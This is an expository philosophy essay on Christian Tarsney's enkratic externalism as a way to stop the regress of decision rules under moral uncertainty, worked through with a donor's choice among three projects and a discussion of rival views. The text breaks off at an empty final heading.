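# Tarsney's solution to the regress of decision rules under moral uncertainty

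## What is the regress of rules for acting under moral uncertainty?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about facts, such as what an action will cause. A person may know exactly what a donation would do for its recipients and still not know how much she owes to strangers. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing under moral uncertainty, but a person can doubt those rules as well. If she needs a further rule to deal with that doubt, she can doubt the further rule too. This is the regress of decision rules, or the metanormative regress. Christian Tarsney argued in *Metanormative Regress* (2024) that the regress stops at one rule of rationality, which binds people whether or not they believe it.

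### Three rules and one choice

Suppose a donor, Nora, can fund one of three projects. Project A serves school meals with meat to undernourished children. Project B campaigns against cages for hens. Project C serves plant-based school meals, which nourish the children almost as well and replace much of the meat the schools now buy.

Nora is unsure which of three moral theories is true. According to T1, only human welfare matters. T2 is a form of utilitarianism that counts animal suffering equally, and T3 is a theory of rights on which confining animals is a grave wrong. The table lists her credence in each theory (her degree of belief, between 0 and 1) and the choiceworthiness of each project according to that theory. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the objective reasons for it, all things considered.

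| Theory | Nora's credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| T2 | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| T3 | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The table assumes that all three theories measure choiceworthiness on the same scale, which is disputed. Each theory permits only the project with its highest score.

Under My Favorite Theory (MFT), Nora acts on the theory in which she has most credence. That is T1, so she funds A.

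Under My Favorite Option (MFO), she funds the option most likely to be permissible, which is B. B is permissible if either T2 or T3 is true, which has a probability of 0.6. A is permissible only if T1 is true, which has a probability of 0.4. C is not permissible under any theory, because every theory ranks another option above it.

Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), she averages each project's scores, weighted by her credence in each theory. A's average is 0.4 × 10 = 4, B's is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and C's is 9 because it scores 9 under both theories, so she funds C.

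It may look odd that MEC leads her to the one project that is impermissible according to every theory she takes seriously. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024), Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill discuss a case from Frank Jackson with the same structure. A doctor, Jill, can treat a skin complaint with a drug that will relieve it without fully curing it. Of two other drugs, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, each of these two drugs has an expected value of 0, while the safe drug has a value of 90. Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug, although she is certain that one of the other two is better.

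All three rules face objections. MFT depends on how finely a person divides up theories. If Nora treated T2 and T3 as two versions of one theory, that theory would hold 0.6 of her credence and MFT would lead her to B. Johan Gustafsson defended MFT with Olle Torpman in 2014 but gave it up in 2022 because it can lead a person into a series of choices that is worse in expectation, by every theory she takes seriously, than another series open to her. MFO ignores how wrong an act might be, so it ranks a 49 per cent chance of an atrocity as better than a 51 per cent chance of a trivial wrong. MEC avoids that result but requires the common scale, which some philosophers deny exists.

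### Doubt about the rules

Nora therefore has reason to spread her credence over rules as well as theories. Suppose she has 0.4 in MFT, 0.1 in MFO, 0.3 in MEC and 0.2 in a cautious variant of MEC that gives extra weight to bad results and also selects C. It seems that she now needs a rule for choosing under doubt about rules. She could follow the rule in which she has most credence, which is MFT, and fund A. Or she could fund the project that the correct rule most probably permits, which is C, with 0.5 against 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. These two new rules disagree, much as MFT and MFO did one step earlier, and Nora has no more right to be certain of either than she had to be certain of MFT or MFO. Any rule for choosing between them would also be open to doubt.

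An endless series of this kind is a problem if we assume that a person chooses rationally only if a rule guides her, and that a rule she doubts can guide her only once she has dealt with the doubt using a further rule that she accepts. If she has doubts at every step, and the rules she takes seriously disagree at every step, then no rule can guide her, and she could not rationally choose A, B, C or keeping the money.

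Even strong doubt about which rule is correct does not have this effect when all three rules lead to the same choice. If Nora's credence in T1 were 0.95, she would fund A under MFT, under MFO (0.95 against 0.05) and under MEC (9.5 against 9 for C and 0.5 for B).

The rules do not always come to agree in this way after a few steps. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) constructed a case in which they never do. An agent has a credence of 18/23 in a risk-neutral rule, which tells her to maximize expected choiceworthiness, and 5/23 in a risk-averse rule, which tells her to maximize the expected square root of the difference in choiceworthiness between an option and the worst option. She has the same credences in the corresponding rules at every later step. The risk-neutral rule gives option X a score of 1 and option Y a score of 0, while the risk-averse rule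 gives X a score of 0 and Y a score of 4.

She now moves up one step and applies each rule to that disagreement:

- By the risk-neutral method X gets 18/23 and Y gets 4 × 5/23 = 20/23, so Y wins by 2/23.
- By the risk-averse method X gets 18/23 and Y gets 2 × 5/23 = 10/23, so X wins by 8/23.

Each rule now favours the option the other favoured before, and the risk-averse rule's margin of preference is again four times the risk-neutral rule's. After rescaling, the agent faces the table she started with, except that X and Y have swapped places. One more step swaps them back. The risk-neutral answer therefore alternates between Y and X for ever as she goes further up. MacAskill accepted that in such a case there is no fact about which option is most rational, and thought this tolerable because the case is so unusual.

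### Why the cost of thinking is a separate matter

An older regress about deliberation is easy to confuse with this one. Thinking takes time and effort, so a sensible person asks how long to think before acting. That question also takes time to answer, and so does the question of how long to spend on it. In a draft of *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney (2019) credited discussions of this problem to Sidney Winter, Jon Elster, Barton Lipman, Holly Smith and Hanti Lin, among others, and left the problem to a companion paper.

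To separate the moral regress from the one that arises because deliberation takes effort, Tarsney considered how the moral regress affects an "unbounded agent". She reasons instantly and without effort, is certain of every truth of logic, has coherent credences and knows her own mind perfectly. But she doesn't know every truth that reflection alone might in principle reveal, so she can still be unsure whether utilitarianism is true, or whether maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is the right rule. She therefore still faces the regress of rules, even though deliberation takes her no effort.

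The idealization also bears on whether anyone ever faces the regress. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) pointed out that even if a person can be uncertain at any given level, it does not follow that she can be uncertain at all of them at once. They added that people soon become unable to form the relevant thoughts, and that even working out what uncertainty at level four means is tricky. On the scheme they sketched, a person goes up until she reaches a theory about which she is not uncertain, if only because she has never considered it, and follows that theory. This is a fair point about people, but it does not help an agent who can consider every level, and MacAskill and colleagues conceded that their scheme gives no answer for someone who is uncertain at every level.

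### Norms and their orders

Stating the problem more exactly requires some terms, most of them Tarsney's. A norm is a principle that classifies options as permissible or impermissible. An objective norm assesses options by facts beyond the agent's state of mind, as moral theories typically do. If a project would in fact harm children, an objective norm may forbid Nora to fund it even though she firmly believes it would help them. A subjective norm concerns which choices are rational given the agent's beliefs or evidence. Jill subjectively ought to prescribe the safe drug, even though she objectively ought to prescribe whichever drug is the perfect cure.

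Subjective norms have orders, which depend on the kinds of belief that can change their verdicts.

- A first-order norm takes account of the agent's non-normative beliefs only. "Maximize expected total welfare" is an example. Nora's beliefs about what the meals will do for the children affect what it requires of her, and her doubts about utilitarianism do not.
- A second-order norm also takes account of beliefs about objective or first-order norms, but not of beliefs about higher-order ones. MFT, MFO and MEC are all second-order norms.
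- A third-order norm takes account of beliefs about second-order norms as well. "Follow the second-order norm in which you have most credence" is one.

The numbering has no last member.

Metanormativism is the view that there is at least one true norm of the second order or higher, so what it is rational to do sometimes depends on one's beliefs about norms. MacAskill coined the term and motivated the view with an example. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, in which case the dishes are equally choiceworthy, but she gives some credence to the view that it does, in which case the risotto is better. If Jane ought, in some sense, to order the risotto, then that sense of "ought" depends on her moral uncertainty.

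### Whom a norm binds

The regress depends on distinguishing two ways a belief can matter to a norm. Tarsney calls a norm "sensitive" to a belief if a change in the belief alone can turn a permissible option into an impermissible one, or the reverse. He calls a norm "restricted" by a belief if a change in the belief can affect whether the norm applies to the option at all. As a rough comparison, a person's income affects how much income tax she owes, while where she lives may affect whether she is liable for it at all.

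MFT's verdict depends on Nora's credences in T1, T2 and T3. If she moved 0.15 from T1 to T2, T2 would become her favourite theory, and MFT would permit B instead of A. Her credence in MFT itself doesn't change which option MFT permits. It could still determine whether MFT applies to her, if MFT applied only to people whose credence in it exceeded 0.5. Nora's is 0.4, so MFT would then neither permit nor forbid anything in her case.

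A norm is internal if it has a restriction of this sort and external otherwise. Internalism is the view that every true subjective norm is internal, meaning that it applies only to agents who meet some condition on their normative beliefs, such as believing the norm. An internalist who accepts MEC will hold that it binds Nora only if she is sufficiently convinced of it. Internalism is attractive because it seems harsh to call someone irrational for breaking a rule that she has considered and rejected in good faith. It also lets norms that appear to conflict be true together. Suppose that "maximize expected total welfare" binds only agents with more than 0.5 credence in it, and that everyone ought to follow the first-order norm in which they have most credence. Whenever the welfare norm applies, it is also the norm in which the agent has most credence, so the two never conflict.

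Externalism is the view that at least one true subjective norm applies to agents whatever they believe about it. On an externalist version of MEC, Nora ought to fund C even if she is convinced that MFT is correct. MacAskill and colleagues say that such norms impose "strict liability", a phrase they borrow from John Broome, and they doubt that any theory can avoid them. Even the principle that people should deal with moral uncertainty however they see fit would apply to someone who did not believe it.

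Externalism can take a much stronger form. According to first-order externalism, a true first-order norm binds everyone, and moral uncertainty does not change what one ought to do. In Tarsney's example, eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for the eater than any other diet. First-order externalism then implies that a person ought to eat it even if she has compelling arguments that doing so is almost certainly a serious wrong. This view removes the regress by removing the need for second-order norms, but it also rules out metanormativism. Tarsney wants to be both an externalist and a metanormativist, so he gives external force to a second-order norm, the enkratic principle, which requires people to choose in line with their beliefs about their objective reasons.

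### Earlier notices and the history of the paper

Tarsney credits several earlier writers with noticing the regress, including Ted Lockhart (2000), Andrew Sepielli (2010), Krister Bykvist (2013), MacAskill (2014), Brian Weatherson (2014 and 2019) and Stefan Riedener (2015). They drew different lessons from it. Weatherson took the regress as support for first-order externalism. Bykvist tentatively concluded that what it is rational for someone to prefer when they are uncertain about rationality does not depend on their own views about it.

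MacAskill understood the regress as the objection that it is arbitrary for a theory to take account of uncertainty about morality but not uncertainty about the theory itself. He replied that this objection applies equally to ordinary decision theory, which takes account of uncertainty about facts but not about morality. The only non-arbitrary stopping point would be to ignore uncertainty altogether, which would mean giving up decision theory. His reply shows that the problem is not unique to theories of moral uncertainty, but it does not identify the rule at which an uncertain agent may stop.

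The main elements of Tarsney's answer date from his doctoral work at the University of Maryland. The last chapter of his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017), has sections on the regress argument, on "enkratic externalism", his name for his solution, and on "Two Regress Problems". His curriculum vitae (Tarsney 2025) lists talks on the regress at Uppsala, Reading and Bern between August and November 2017, and one in Jerusalem in June 2018 under the paper's current title. He gave them all before joining the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre for people seeking to do the most good, in September 2018.

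"Version 7" of the paper, dated August 2019, lists Tarsney's affiliation with the Global Priorities Institute. The paper does not appear to have been one of the institute's numbered working papers. The institute began posting working papers on its website only the following month, and its complete list, *All GPI working papers*, includes several others by Tarsney but not this one. *Philosophical Studies* published the article in 2024, in volume 181, issue 5, after he had moved to the University of Texas at Austin. The text the journal accepted omits Version 7's section on two ways in which his solution might fail to block the regress.

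## Must some rule bind people who do not believe it?

If internalism is true and Nora has doubts at every order, it seems she cannot rationally do anything with her money. Tarsney regards this as absurd and concludes that at least one norm binds her whatever she thinks of it.

### The argument premise by premise

In the full argument, a norm "authorizes" an option if it permits the option, or would permit it if the agent's beliefs about norms of that order and above changed just enough for the norm to apply. It "deauthorizes" an option if it forbids the option, or would forbid it after such a change. MFT therefore authorizes project A for Nora even if she has too little credence in MFT for it to bind her.

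- **P1.** An agent may rationally choose an option only if some true subjective norm authorizes it and, given her beliefs, applies to it.
- **P2.** Suppose internalism is true and an unbounded agent has some credence in a norm that deauthorizes an option. Then a true norm of the same order that authorizes the option does not apply to it, unless a true norm of a higher order also authorizes the option and does apply.
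- **L1** (from P1 and P2). If internalism is true and she has doubts of this kind at every order up to m, she may choose the option only if some norm above m authorizes it and she has no credence in any norm of that same order that deauthorizes it.
- **P3.** For every option and every order, rationality requires some credence in a norm of that order that deauthorizes the option.
- **L2** (from L1 and P3). If internalism is true, an unbounded agent with fully rational beliefs may never choose anything.
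- **P4.** An unbounded agent can at least sometimes be fully rational in both her beliefs and her choices.

It follows that internalism is false.

P1 is close to a truism, because a norm here is a set of propositions about what is permissible. If funding C is permissible, some true norm includes that proposition. P4 is also hard to deny. In *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless*, van Capelleveen (2022) discusses an agent whose rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities disagree at every order. Each rule she takes seriously permits at least one option in every situation, so she can be certain that something is permissible. But if permissibility depends on resolving her doubts at higher orders, no option is ever shown to be permissible.

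P1 and P2 are not enough to establish L1. In the 2019 draft, Tarsney derived L1 by elimination, arguing that the agent has credence in a rival to every norm up to order m, so only a norm above m can make the choice permissible. But P2 exempts norms supported by a higher norm, and neither premise requires that support to end in a norm the agent does not doubt. Suppose the true norm at every order authorizes C, Nora doubts each of these norms, and each applies to her because the next one up does. This case is consistent with P1 and P2 but not with L1. The argument therefore also assumes that a chain of support must end somewhere. An internalist has little reason to reject that assumption, since an endless chain never gives Nora a norm she can simply act on.

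### From unbounded agents to people

The argument requires an unbounded agent, who reasons without effort but can still be unsure which norms are true. If reasoning took effort, she might be justified in acting on a norm she doubts because considering higher-order norms was not worth it, and P2 would be open to question. If she learned every truth about norms through reflection, she would have no doubts and P3 would fail.

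Tarsney gives two reasons for thinking that if externalism is true of unbounded agents, it is true of people too. First, under internalism, agents must account for doubts that they could set aside under externalism, and it would be odd if this heavier demand fell only on the agents less able to meet it. Second, people who reason under limits are trying to approximate the choices they would make without them, so as those limits loosen, what is rational for them should approach what is rational for an unbounded agent.

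An example in the 2019 draft can be adapted to Nora. Suppose MFO is the true second-order norm and binds unbounded agents whatever they believe, but Nora is almost certain of MFT. An unbounded agent with the same beliefs would have to fund B. If internalism were true of people, Nora would not have to. Yet the only calculation required is comparing 0.6 with 0.4, which she can do as well as anyone.

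An internalist might reply that people deserve leniency because it is hard for them to know the truth about norms. But an unbounded agent has no special insight into basic norms, so by the same reasoning she would deserve leniency too.

### The disputed premises

Tarsney identifies P2 and P3 as the premises an internalist can resist. P2 rests on the idea that a person cannot guide her behaviour by norms she doubts. This does not follow from the definition of internalism, which is only that norms apply conditionally. P2 is fairly lenient, because it requires her to move to a higher level of norms only if some norm she takes seriously deauthorizes the option. If Nora's credence were divided between MEC and its cautious variant, which both select C, she could fund C without settling which was right.

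P3 requires some uncertainty about every verdict at every order. One defence appeals to regularity, the principle that only logical truths deserve a credence of 1 and only logical falsehoods a credence of 0. Another is that people have less to go on in judging norms than in physics, where certainty is already out of reach. Disagreement also supports P3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes the view that when an equally informed and thoughtful person draws a different conclusion from the same evidence, one has reason to worry that one has reasoned badly.

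Anyone who finds P3 too strong can replace it with the claim that most agents, in most situations, are permitted to be uncertain at every order. P4 must then become the stronger claim that, for most agents in most situations, no permissible set of credences should leave them without a permissible option. Tarsney would even give up P3 and argue that, if doubt at every order is irrational, the penalty should still not be "total practical paralysis". These versions assume less about which beliefs are permissible and rely more on the claim that a doubter must have a permissible option.

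### Do the rules agree in the end?

An internalist could reject P3 if, apart from a few odd cases, all the norms an agent takes seriously authorized the same options from some order upward. Tarsney calls this hypothesis Convergence. The best support for it is a theorem that Philip Trammell published in 2021.

In Trammell's framework, a rule scores an option by combining the scores that rules one order down give it, and all the scores are on the same scale. The theorem assumes that the agent has credence in only finitely many rules at each order and that each rule scores every option. It also assumes that when the scores a rule combines differ, the rule's own score lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.

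Suppose one moral theory scores an option at 0 and another at 10. Rule R averages the two scores with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and rule S with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At each later step, rules with the same weights average the scores from R and S.

| Step | R | S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theories | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5.53 | 5.26 | 0.27 |

Both scores approach 70/13, or about 5.38. If the only alternative were certain to score 5, R and S would disagree at steps 1 and 2 about which option was better, and agree from step 3 onwards. If the alternative scored exactly 70/13, they would disagree at every finite step, because one score would always be above 70/13 and the other below it.

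The gap closes in this example because the weights stay the same. If rules could differ from one order to the next, compromise alone would not be enough to close it. Suppose step n, starting from n = 2, multiplies the gap by 1 − 1/n². A gap of 10 falls to 7.5, then to about 6.67, then to 6.25. After step N, the fraction left is (N + 1)/(2N), which tends to one half, so the gap never falls below 5 even though every rule is a compromise.

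Trammell has two versions of the theorem. One also assumes that small changes in the scores a rule combines make only small changes in its result, and that the same rule is correct at every order. The scores then approach a single value as the finite orders rise. The other version works without these two assumptions but continues into infinite orders. A rule at the first infinite order can take all the earlier scores into account, and its score must fall strictly inside the remaining gap of 5, so the gap shrinks again and eventually closes as the orders continue.

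On Trammell's view, MacAskill's case of two rules that swap their verdicts forever is not a counterexample. It depends on rescaling the scores after each step, whereas Trammell keeps every order on one scale. It also uses a square-root rule whose results depend on the choice of units. The square root of 4 is 2, but in units four times as large the same score is 1 and its square root is 1, which equals 4 in the original units.

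The more serious difficulty is that the theorem excludes rules people defend, such as MFT, which adopts the favourite theory's score outright instead of compromising. A rule that always takes the lowest score and one that always takes the highest would keep the gap at 10 at every order. Even a single uncompromising rule can distort the result. Suppose an option has a 0.99 chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, and at every order the agent has a credence of 0.99 in averaging and 0.01 in taking the lowest possible score. Averaging gives 0.99 at the first order, about 0.98 at the second, and less than 0.0001 by order 917. The rules converge, but they end up ranking a certain score of 0.0001 above a 99 per cent chance of scoring 1.

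Tarsney adds that many moral theories rank options without scoring them or leave some unranked. An unbounded agent should also plausibly have some credence in infinitely many rules whose scores have no upper limit, so there would be no highest score for compromise to lower. The theorem gives an internalist an answer only for a restricted class of agents, while P3 concerns all agents.

Sepielli suggests in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* that higher-order rules may at least eliminate some options. They may agree on doing either A or B rather than C, D or E, even if they never choose between A and B. Tarsney replied in the 2019 draft that eliminating some options does not show that any particular remaining option is permissible. And if an agent has some credence at every order in a norm permitting each option, no option is ever eliminated.

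### Doubts that a person does not feel

Andrew Sepielli's other response concerns P2. In The Philosophers' Magazine in 2014, he distinguished dispositional uncertainty, the attitude he has to any claim he would not bet his life on, from conscious uncertainty, which involves a feeling of directionlessness. He is dispositionally uncertain what the strings on a guitar are but can play a chord without thinking, whereas on a banjo he is consciously uncertain and has to try. He argued that a person needs a rule only when she is consciously uncertain, and that the regress ends because conscious uncertainty eventually does.

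Sepielli did not think this was enough. He imagined a doctor who is unsure whether a child may take a medicine. She might write the prescription despite her doubts, or after a swig of coffee makes her confident. The child's parents have no reason to prefer the confident prescription. He concluded that losing one's conscious doubts explains how people act, but does not make their acts any less reckless. Rules for moral uncertainty can only forestall recklessness. It is better to take a leap of faith after weighing several such rules than to act on one as though it had no rivals, and better still to leap only after also weighing rules for choosing among them.

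Tarsney takes this to imply that agents can never fully meet the demands of rationality. He finds that plausible for people but much less so for unbounded agents, and thinks we should accept it only if nothing better is available. The distinction is also awkward to apply to an unbounded agent, because she has perfect access to her own beliefs and so cannot overlook a doubt as a practised guitarist does.

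### Four more ways out

Tarsney lists four other replies, the last of which he added after the 2019 draft. He says he does not find them promising, but he does not evaluate them.

An internalist could reject P2 by setting a threshold below certainty. Nora may then act on a norm once she is confident enough of its verdict, or her credence in opposing norms is negligible. With a threshold of 0.9, none of her projects qualifies at the level of MFT and its rivals, where the best supported, C, has only 0.5. She must go up a level, and nothing guarantees that any project will reach 0.9 at that level or any higher one. Lowering the threshold would help more people act. But Nora can also doubt where the threshold lies, and if it applies to her whatever she believes about it, the internalist has accepted a standard that does not depend on her beliefs.

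P3 would be false if rationality required certainty of every truth about rationality. The nearest view in the literature is the Fixed Point Thesis, which Titelbaum states in *Rationality's Fixed Point*. It says that mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality. This is weaker than the reply needs, because it implies that false beliefs about those requirements are irrational, but not that every credence in a false norm is. The thesis does respond to a real puzzle, which Field (2019) sets out in *It's OK to Make Mistakes* while rejecting the thesis. Suppose rationality requires Nora to fund C, but she rationally believes that it requires her to fund A. If she must also do what she believes rationality requires, she faces inconsistent demands.

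Forbidding such mistakes would remove the puzzle, but it would make internalism much less attractive. Internalism was appealing because it seemed harsh to condemn someone for rejecting a rule in good faith. An internalist who gives this reply condemns someone for merely doubting the rule, and leaves her no permissible option.

One can also reject P4 and accept that full rationality is out of reach. People often fall short of ideals that still help them choose better. But L2 makes every option impermissible, so both funding C and burning the money would be impermissible. To explain why burning the money is worse, the internalist needs a ranking of irrational acts, and that ranking would have to apply to Nora even if she rejected it.

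The remaining reply is to give up the single overall "ought". Nora ought to do one thing at the second order and perhaps another at the third, and there would be no further fact about what she ought to do all things considered. Sepielli defends a view of this sort, on which what is right at each level is the best try at doing what one has reason to do at the levels below. He argues that an agent can never face a conflict between levels. If she is certain of a rule at one level, she acts on it and need not look higher, and if she is uncertain, that level gives her no guidance that could conflict with anything else.

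Sepielli's view may show that the different "oughts" are consistent, but it does not help someone who is uncertain at every order. Sepielli concedes that such a person may have to take an unguided leap. The view also does not clearly rescue internalism. As Tarsney describes it, the true norm at each order applies to the agent even though she is uncertain about it, which looks like externalism at every order.

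### An argument without a regress

Tarsney's Argument from Fallibility reaches the same conclusion without appealing to unbounded agents or higher orders. It starts from the claim that internalism implies a threshold of credence, t, such that a true norm permits an option only if the agent's credence that it is permissible is at least t, and forbids one only if her credence that it is impermissible is at least t. Tarsney then adds that people can be so wrong about what is rational that their credence in the correct verdict falls below t.

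Suppose t is 0.5 and it would be irrational for Nora to keep the money, although her credence that she may keep it is 0.6. A true norm would then forbid an option that she thinks is probably permissible. This is inconsistent with internalism, so either Nora cannot make such a mistake or internalism is false.

It would be strange if she could not be wrong about what rationality requires of her. If she knew about the threshold, she could move from a credence of 0.47 that she must fund C to certainty that she need not. The truth of her beliefs about what is rational would also depend only on those beliefs, so they would not be about anything. Lowering the threshold makes little difference. Even if a norm bound everyone except those who were certain it was wrong, anyone who became certain that an act was permissible, however foolishly, would be right because of that certainty and could disregard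 all later evidence.

In the 2019 draft, Tarsney gave a shorter version, the "Simple Argument for Externalism". The argument is that, whatever rationality consists in, there is some condition that every rational agent must meet, and a person can be less than certain that she must meet it. The requirement therefore binds people whatever they believe about it. An internalist could accept this and concede very little, because the condition might be "follow the norms you accept". That requirement applies to everyone, but what each person must do to meet it depends on her own beliefs. The 2024 version is harder to evade because it concerns mistakes about particular options.

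The argument's first premise can still be questioned. Tarsney says this premise expresses the core motivation of internalism, but by his own account a norm is also internal if it applies only to people with enough credence in the norm itself. Suppose MEC binds only those who believe it. Nora believes it, but she miscalculates and concludes that she must fund A. Her credence that C is permissible is close to zero, yet MEC applies to her and requires C. This kind of internalist can therefore admit that people make mistakes about what is rational.

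An unbounded agent could not make that mistake, because her credence in a verdict is never lower than her credence in a norm she knows entails it. The first premise is therefore safer for unbounded agents than for people. Tarsney nevertheless thinks the argument applies even more to people, whose false beliefs about rationality are more obvious.

This internalist can easily handle errors of arithmetic. The case is harder if Nora understands MEC perfectly but rejects it in favor of MFT. If MFT then binds her, she cannot be wrong about which principle to follow, and the objection to infallibility applies again. If no norm binds her, she has no permissible option, which is the paralysis that P4 was meant to exclude.

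## How does Tarsney stop the regress, and at what cost?

According to Tarsney's enkratic externalism, the enkratic principle is the only norm of practical rationality that binds people whatever they believe about it.

### Two commitments

An objective reason is a consideration that counts for or against an option from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. Tarsney's first commitment is that practical rationality means responding appropriately to one's beliefs about such reasons. If Nora believes that a feature of a project makes it choiceworthy to some degree, she should be inclined towards the project to that degree. If she believes that a feature, such as the colour of a charity's logo, does not matter, it should not influence her.

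Tarsney's second commitment is that a belief about what is rational is not a belief about objective reasons. Suppose Nora wrongly accepts My Favorite Theory (MFT) and infers that rationality requires her to fund A. She has learned nothing new about hungry children or caged hens, so her beliefs about her objective reasons have not changed. If they favoured C before, they still do.

Tarsney's second commitment is only that rationality and objective reasons are different concepts, so a person's beliefs about one can change while her beliefs about the other stay the same. He takes no side in philosophers' debate over whether an act's irrationality is itself a reason against it.

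The view is a form of metanormativism because, under the first commitment, Nora's moral uncertainty affects what she ought rationally to do. It is also a form of externalism because, under the second, her doubts about MFT and its rivals do not directly affect what she ought rationally to do.

### From a simple principle to a complete rule

Tarsney starts from a familiar version of the enkratic principle:

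- **EP1.** Rationality requires that, if a person believes she objectively ought to choose an option, she chooses it.

If "believes" means "is certain", EP1 is hard to reject but rarely applies. Nora is not certain that she ought to fund any particular project, so EP1 requires nothing of her. If "believes" means "thinks more likely than not", EP1 can require a bad choice. Nora has a credence of 0.6 that B is the best project, so she would have to fund B and accept a 0.4 chance that it is worth 0, although C is worth 9 whichever theory is true.

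A better principle would take account of how strong her reasons might be as well as how likely they are. Following a suggestion by Ralph Wedgwood, Tarsney generalizes EP1 to maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC):

- **EP2.** A person may rationally choose an option if and only if no available option has greater expected choiceworthiness.

One can defend EP2 as the proportionate response to possible reasons, since it weights each reason by its probability and strength. One can also defend it with standard arguments for maximizing expected utility, such as the argument that people who depart from it can be led into a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

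EP2 stops the regress because it classifies every option in every situation, regardless of what a person believes about EP2. There can then be no true third-order norm that takes account of Nora's credences in MFT, MEC and the rest. If such a norm ever disagreed with EP2, two true norms would contradict each other. If it always agreed with EP2, its verdicts would not vary with those credences, so it would not be a third-order norm.

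In the 2019 draft, Tarsney first stated MEC as a requirement to choose an option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, and then noticed a gap. Suppose Nora can also fund project D, which scores 9 on every theory, like C. The first version forbids A and B, but it does not establish that she may choose either C or D. If every other norm binds only people who believe it, she needs a norm she accepts to choose between them, and the regress begins again. The "if and only if" in EP2 closes the gap by permitting both.

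The same gap arises when an option has no expected value, which can happen if its possible gains and losses both add up to infinity. That option is then neither better nor worse in expectation than any other, so a rule that only forbids inferior options does not settle the choice. EP2 permits that option, along with the best of the options that do have expected values.

### Acting on a rule one believes to be false

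An internalist can object without claiming that people must be certain of a rule to act on it. Suppose Nora studies powerful arguments against MEC and reasonably becomes 98 per cent confident in MFT. According to enkratic externalism, she must still fund C, although she has excellent grounds for thinking that rationality requires her to fund A. Philosophers introduced subjective norms so that rational choice could depend on how things look to the person choosing. Tarsney conceded in the draft that the view seems "paradoxically" to offend the spirit of the enkratic principle.

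He replied that rationality is important because it aligns people's choices with their beliefs about what matters. It matters that Nora does what she has most reason to do. In the draft, following Niko Kolodny, he held that acting rationally matters only insofar as it generally helps her do this. She can therefore do something she believes is irrational without neglecting anything she cares about. Funding C scores 9 on every theory she takes seriously, and her confidence in MFT gives her no reason to think that this is worth less.

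The published version better accommodates people who think that rationality matters in itself. Suppose Nora believes that acting irrationally is objectively bad by 10 points on her scale. Since she is 98 per cent confident that only A is rational, she should subtract at least 9.8 from C, leaving at most −0.8, and at most 0.2 from A, leaving at least 3.8. B also falls below zero, so MEC now requires her to fund A. MEC is still a second-order norm, because her belief in MFT affects its verdict only through her belief that irrational acts are bad. The internalist's complaint therefore applies mainly to people who think an act is irrational but do not think that this counts heavily against it. It is less troubling that such people should sometimes act against their beliefs about rationality.

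Tarsney acknowledged in 2019 that his solution still has a drawback. Norms of rationality can guide people who are uncertain about facts or morality, but on his view they cannot guide people who are uncertain about rationality. If Nora asks whether to use MFT or MEC, the correct answer is MEC, but she has already considered the case for MEC and rejected it.

Enkratic externalism solves the regress if a solution only has to ensure that a doubter has a permissible option, because Nora may fund C however many orders of doubt she has. But the regress also arose from a demand for guidance, namely that a person should be able to resolve each doubt using a rule she accepts. Tarsney rejects that demand for doubts about rationality instead of meeting it. If his Argument from Fallibility is sound, his rivals cannot meet it either, because any general theory of rationality will apply to some people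 who reject it.

In the draft, Tarsney compared the problem to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q", but will not conclude Q until Achilles adds the premise that Q follows from the other two. The Tortoise then asks for another premise of the same kind, and so on forever. Many philosophers conclude that a rule of inference is something people reason with, not a premise they reason from. Tarsney suggested that the enkratic principle has the same role in practical reasoning, but he pointed out that the Tortoise never doubts the rule of inference. The story may therefore show that a rule can guide someone without serving as a premise, but not that it can bind someone who thinks it false.

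### Why not the true moral theory?

Once Tarsney allows that one rule may bind people who reject it, first-order externalists can ask why the true moral theory should not be that rule. Brian Weatherson, whom Tarsney quotes, makes this challenge. He argues that every theorist has to be "a little bit externalist", and that it is better to hold people to a standard about what is genuinely valuable than to a technical rule about moral uncertainty.

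First-order externalists also have reasons for treating moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about facts. Weatherson argues that a good person cares about happiness and suffering, and that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetish. Elizabeth Harman argues that ignorance of the facts can excuse a person from blame but ignorance of morality cannot. Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, adds that moral facts are accessible in principle, while facts about the world may not be. MITE is his name for a rule much like MEC.

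Tarsney argues that his disagreement with these philosophers is substantive, even if they are discussing what is morally right and he is discussing what is rational. It would be merely verbal, he says, only if they accepted that moral uncertainty affects what is rational, and they do not. Harman says that nothing normatively important depends on how to compare value across conflicting moral theories, and Hedden denies that there is any interesting sense of "ought" that depends on uncertainty about fundamental moral facts.

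In the 2019 draft, Tarsney answered Weatherson's challenge by arguing that some version of the enkratic principle follows from the concept of rationality. "Maximize pleasure minus pain" does not follow from that concept, because it is a claim about what reasons there are. The argument is persuasive for EP1 when EP1 covers only cases of certainty, since a person who is certain that one option is best and chooses another seems incoherent. It is less persuasive for MEC, because two people can agree about the possible reasons for an act and their probabilities but disagree about how much risk to take, and it is not obvious that either has misunderstood the word "rational".

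Tarsney also argues that first-order externalism conflicts with even the weakest reading of EP1. If impartial utilitarianism is true and binds everyone, a person who is certain that she ought to favour her family is rationally forbidden to do what she is certain she has most reason to do. First-order externalists can accept this result, perhaps by denying that anyone could be rationally certain of a false moral theory, so he gives more weight to a case in which the person's certainty is correct.

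### The angel's present

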